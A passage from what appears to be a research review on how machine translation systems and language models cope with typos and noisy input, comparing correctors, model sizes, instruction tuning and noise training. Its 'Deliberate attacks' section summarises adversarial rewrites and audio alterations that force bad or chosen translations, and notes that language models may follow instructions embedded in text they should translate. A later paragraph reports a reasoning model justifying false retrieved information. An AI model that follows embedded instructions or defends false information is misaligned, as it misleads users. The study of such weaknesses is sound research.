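Peters and Martins tried two correctors. One was JamSpell, a conventional spell-checker that considers sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other was mT5-Large, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on pairs of noisy and clean English. It can use the whole sentence as context, but it is much slower and sometimes invents text.

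When every word contained a swap, the damaged sentences had a chrF similarity of 40 to the originals. JamSpell raised this to 76, and mT5 raised it to 86. For dropped letters, JamSpell raised the similarity from 47 to 64, and mT5 raised it to 83.

When at least half of the words were damaged, correction with mT5 raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. On clean text, mT5 lowered scores by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by at most half a point, so a developer using OPUS would risk little by correcting all input.

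On Reddit comments, however, both correctors lowered the scores of all four models by at least a point:

| Model | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best version of each sentence | Fine-tuned, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 | – |

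With Tower as the translator, correcting the comments with mT5 improved 29% of the translations and made 35% worse. JamSpell improved 9% and made 24% worse. Both correctors may have changed names and slang more often than they repaired typos, because the comments contain few spelling errors and the correctors were trained on other kinds of text.

The "best version" column shows the result of always choosing the best option from the original sentence and its two corrections. Choosing required the reference translations, so this result is an upper limit, not a usable method. Fine-tuning still scored higher for both OPUS and NLLB. A quality estimation model could choose without references, but it would have to judge slang and typos reliably.

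### Newer models

All four systems are now old. Zhao and colleagues tested newer open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, they compared three sources of typos on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, using English, German, French and Hindi. The table shows its translation scores, where higher is better.

| Source of typos | 10% typo rate | 40% typo rate | 70% typo rate |
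|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter errors | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues' keyboard-based generator | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Corrections from Wikipedia's edit history | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |

The source of the typos hardly mattered at a noise level of 10%. As noise rose from 10% to 70%, the model lost 16% of its score with keyboard-based typos, 32% with random errors and 36% with errors from Wikipedia. Some edits in the Wikipedia list replaced a word with one of a different meaning, so part of that loss may not come from typos. The keyboard-based generator may also understate the harm from typos, since it never changes numbers or the first letter of a word. It imitates physical keyboards, so it doesn't cover errors people make on phones or mistakes that autocorrect adds.

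Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English. In translation from English, the typos are in English, which is usually the most common language in a model's training data. Across all the tasks, including question answering and mathematics, a 10% typo rate lowered Gemma's average results by 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French, but by 9.7% in Arabic, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Qwen's results fell by 17.5% in Bengali but only 4.7% in Russian.

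A low-resource language causes less difficulty when it is only the target. *Lius* (2026) describes a model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. In one example, the Indonesian word *kemudian* ("then") was missing its first letter, and the model still translated it as *abis itu*, roughly "after that". The typos were in Indonesian, which has far more written text than Kupang Malay. This is also one of only a few examples in the paper, not a measurement.

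Findings differ on whether instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, makes it more robust to noise. Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, repeated part of Peters and Martins' test on their own 7-billion-parameter translation model. With an error in every English word, the BLEU loss for English to Spanish was 18 to 21 percentage points smaller after instruction tuning than before. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved results on clean text but did not make models more robust.

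The two results may be compatible. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used instructions that mostly concerned translation and related tasks, while Zhao and colleagues tested general assistants on several tasks. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also divided the drop in score by the clean score, while Zhao and colleagues compared the number of points lost. A model that starts with a higher score can lose more points and still keep a larger share of its score.

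In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, adding up to three examples to the prompt raised scores but hardly changed the gap between clean and noisy input. Nishimwe and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from 2024, in which language models learned from noisy prompt examples to handle user-generated text.

Typos in the instruction can matter, as can typos in the sentence to translate. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that errors in the prompt affected all the language models it tested, to a similar degree across languages. OPUS and NLLB don't have this problem because they take no written instructions. A developer who writes the prompt once can proofread it, but in a chat the user writes both the instruction and the text.

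### Deliberate attacks

A model that copes with random typos may still be vulnerable to someone who looks for its weaknesses. Being robust to misspellings does little to protect it against fluent rewrites like those of Zogaj and colleagues. The most frequent word pairs in those rewrites include "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", which suggests that the rewriting model relied partly on idioms.

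The translation systems in that experiment were NLLB and OPUS, so the results don't show how well large language models would resist the attack. But the attack did carry over from one system to another. A rewriting model trained only to mislead NLLB lowered NLLB's quality score from 0.63 to 0.54 and OPUS's from 0.62 to 0.50. Human judges also found that the rewrites lowered the quality of NLLB's German translations, although the training had used only Italian ones.

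Attackers can also make a model produce a translation of their choosing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does this to models such as Seamless by altering sound recordings. Larger alterations generally worked better but were easier to hear. Success depended strongly on the target language and hardly at all on the language of the recording.

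Large language models may respond to an instruction or question in the source text instead of translating it, a weakness that older translation systems mostly lack. Neither a spelling corrector nor training on typos would help, because such a sentence can be perfectly spelled.

### Why are newer models more robust?

Neither size nor the number of languages can fully explain why OPUS degraded the most, although it was by far the smallest system in the comparison and the only one limited to single language pairs. Peters and Martins tested these explanations by adding three more multilingual models. On text with swapped letters, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB behaved much like the 3.3-billion version, but M2M, which has 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. A 600-million-parameter NLLB, half the size of M2M, degraded less than M2M but more than the larger NLLB models.

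Within a family of similar models, larger ones still seem to handle noise better. The table shows the share of its clean score that each of Zhao and colleagues' instruction-tuned models lost at a 10% typo rate, averaged over translation and the other tasks.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
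| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Tokenisation does not fully explain why GPT-3.5 translated text with keyboard typos far better than OPUS. The typos raised GPT-3.5's average from 1.24 pieces per English word to 2.23, not far below the 2.71 for OPUS, so GPT-3.5 also received badly fragmented words.

A second test, on Korean, suggests that the overlap between clean and noisy token sequences does not decide robustness. Tower splits clean Korean into 6.4 pieces per word, close to single letters or bytes, so a typo leaves more of the sequence unchanged. With a swap in every word, the overlap was 50% for Tower and 28% for NLLB, but Tower lost 26.2 COMET points and NLLB lost 22.9.

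The most plausible remaining explanation is the training data. Web text is full of typos, so a model trained on enough of it will have seen many common misspellings in contexts that show what they mean. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is why realistic typos do less harm than random ones. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), which tested tasks other than translation in six languages, likewise credits the mT5 models' good results to their massive training data and not to model size alone.

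Tower's results also suggest that training data affects how well a model handles noise. Swapped letters lowered its scores by 17 to 19 points when it translated from English and by 26 to 29 points when it translated into English. Tower is based on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. NLLB, whose training centred on translations, showed no such difference. With dropped letters, though, the difference between Tower's two directions was small for every language except Korean.

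Familiarity with common misspellings can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 did well at translating text with a swap in every word, which hardly anyone publishes. A strong language model may be able to infer damaged words from the remaining letters and the context. Issam and colleagues found signs of such a process in translation models, whose encoders detect a grammatical error before correcting the word's vector. Parts of the attention mechanism, which they call "Robustness Heads", contribute to this process, and models rely on them more after fine-tuning on errors. Noise training may therefore strengthen an ability the model already has.

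None of these comparisons separates the effect of typos in the training data from the effect of having more data. That would require training two models on the same text, one with the typos and one without.

### Where training on noise may still help

Noise training can help small models the most. A moderate number of typos lowered the scores of the smallest Gemma and OLMo models by nearly 10%. Small models are also the practical choice on a phone or where thousands of sentences must be translated quickly, and training one on noise takes far less computing than retraining a large model. Where speed matters less, a corrector is an alternative for text with many ordinary typos.

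Noise training probably also still helps for languages with little training text. No translation experiment here settles this, but *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) suggests it with results on detecting events in Bangla news. A large Bangla model of an older type lost 14.6 points on noisy text, and 7.9 after training on a mixture of clean text and speech-recognition output. General language models were more robust before this training and gained less from it.

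Dedicated training also makes sense for noise that is rare on the web. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) proposes it for ancient manuscripts, which have gaps where the material is damaged. Its program simulates gaps, substituted letters and swapped letters, and varies the amount of each. A gap can remove information that no model can recover, so the original translation is a safe training target only when the rest of the sentence shows what is missing.

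Some translation systems search a database for background information and add it to the prompt, which creates another source of noise. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that language models were highly sensitive to retrieved text with the wrong meaning, especially in low-resource languages. The models became more confident as their accuracy fell, and a reasoning model tended to justify the false information. Fine-tuning made the models more robust but worsened their translations when the retrieved information was correct.

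Developers can also train a language model on noisy text before it learns any particular task. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa. According to its title, continued pre-training on text with character noise makes language models "robust few-shot learners". This training uses ordinary text in one language, so it needs no gold translations, but it may not improve translation as much as training on noisy sentence pairs.
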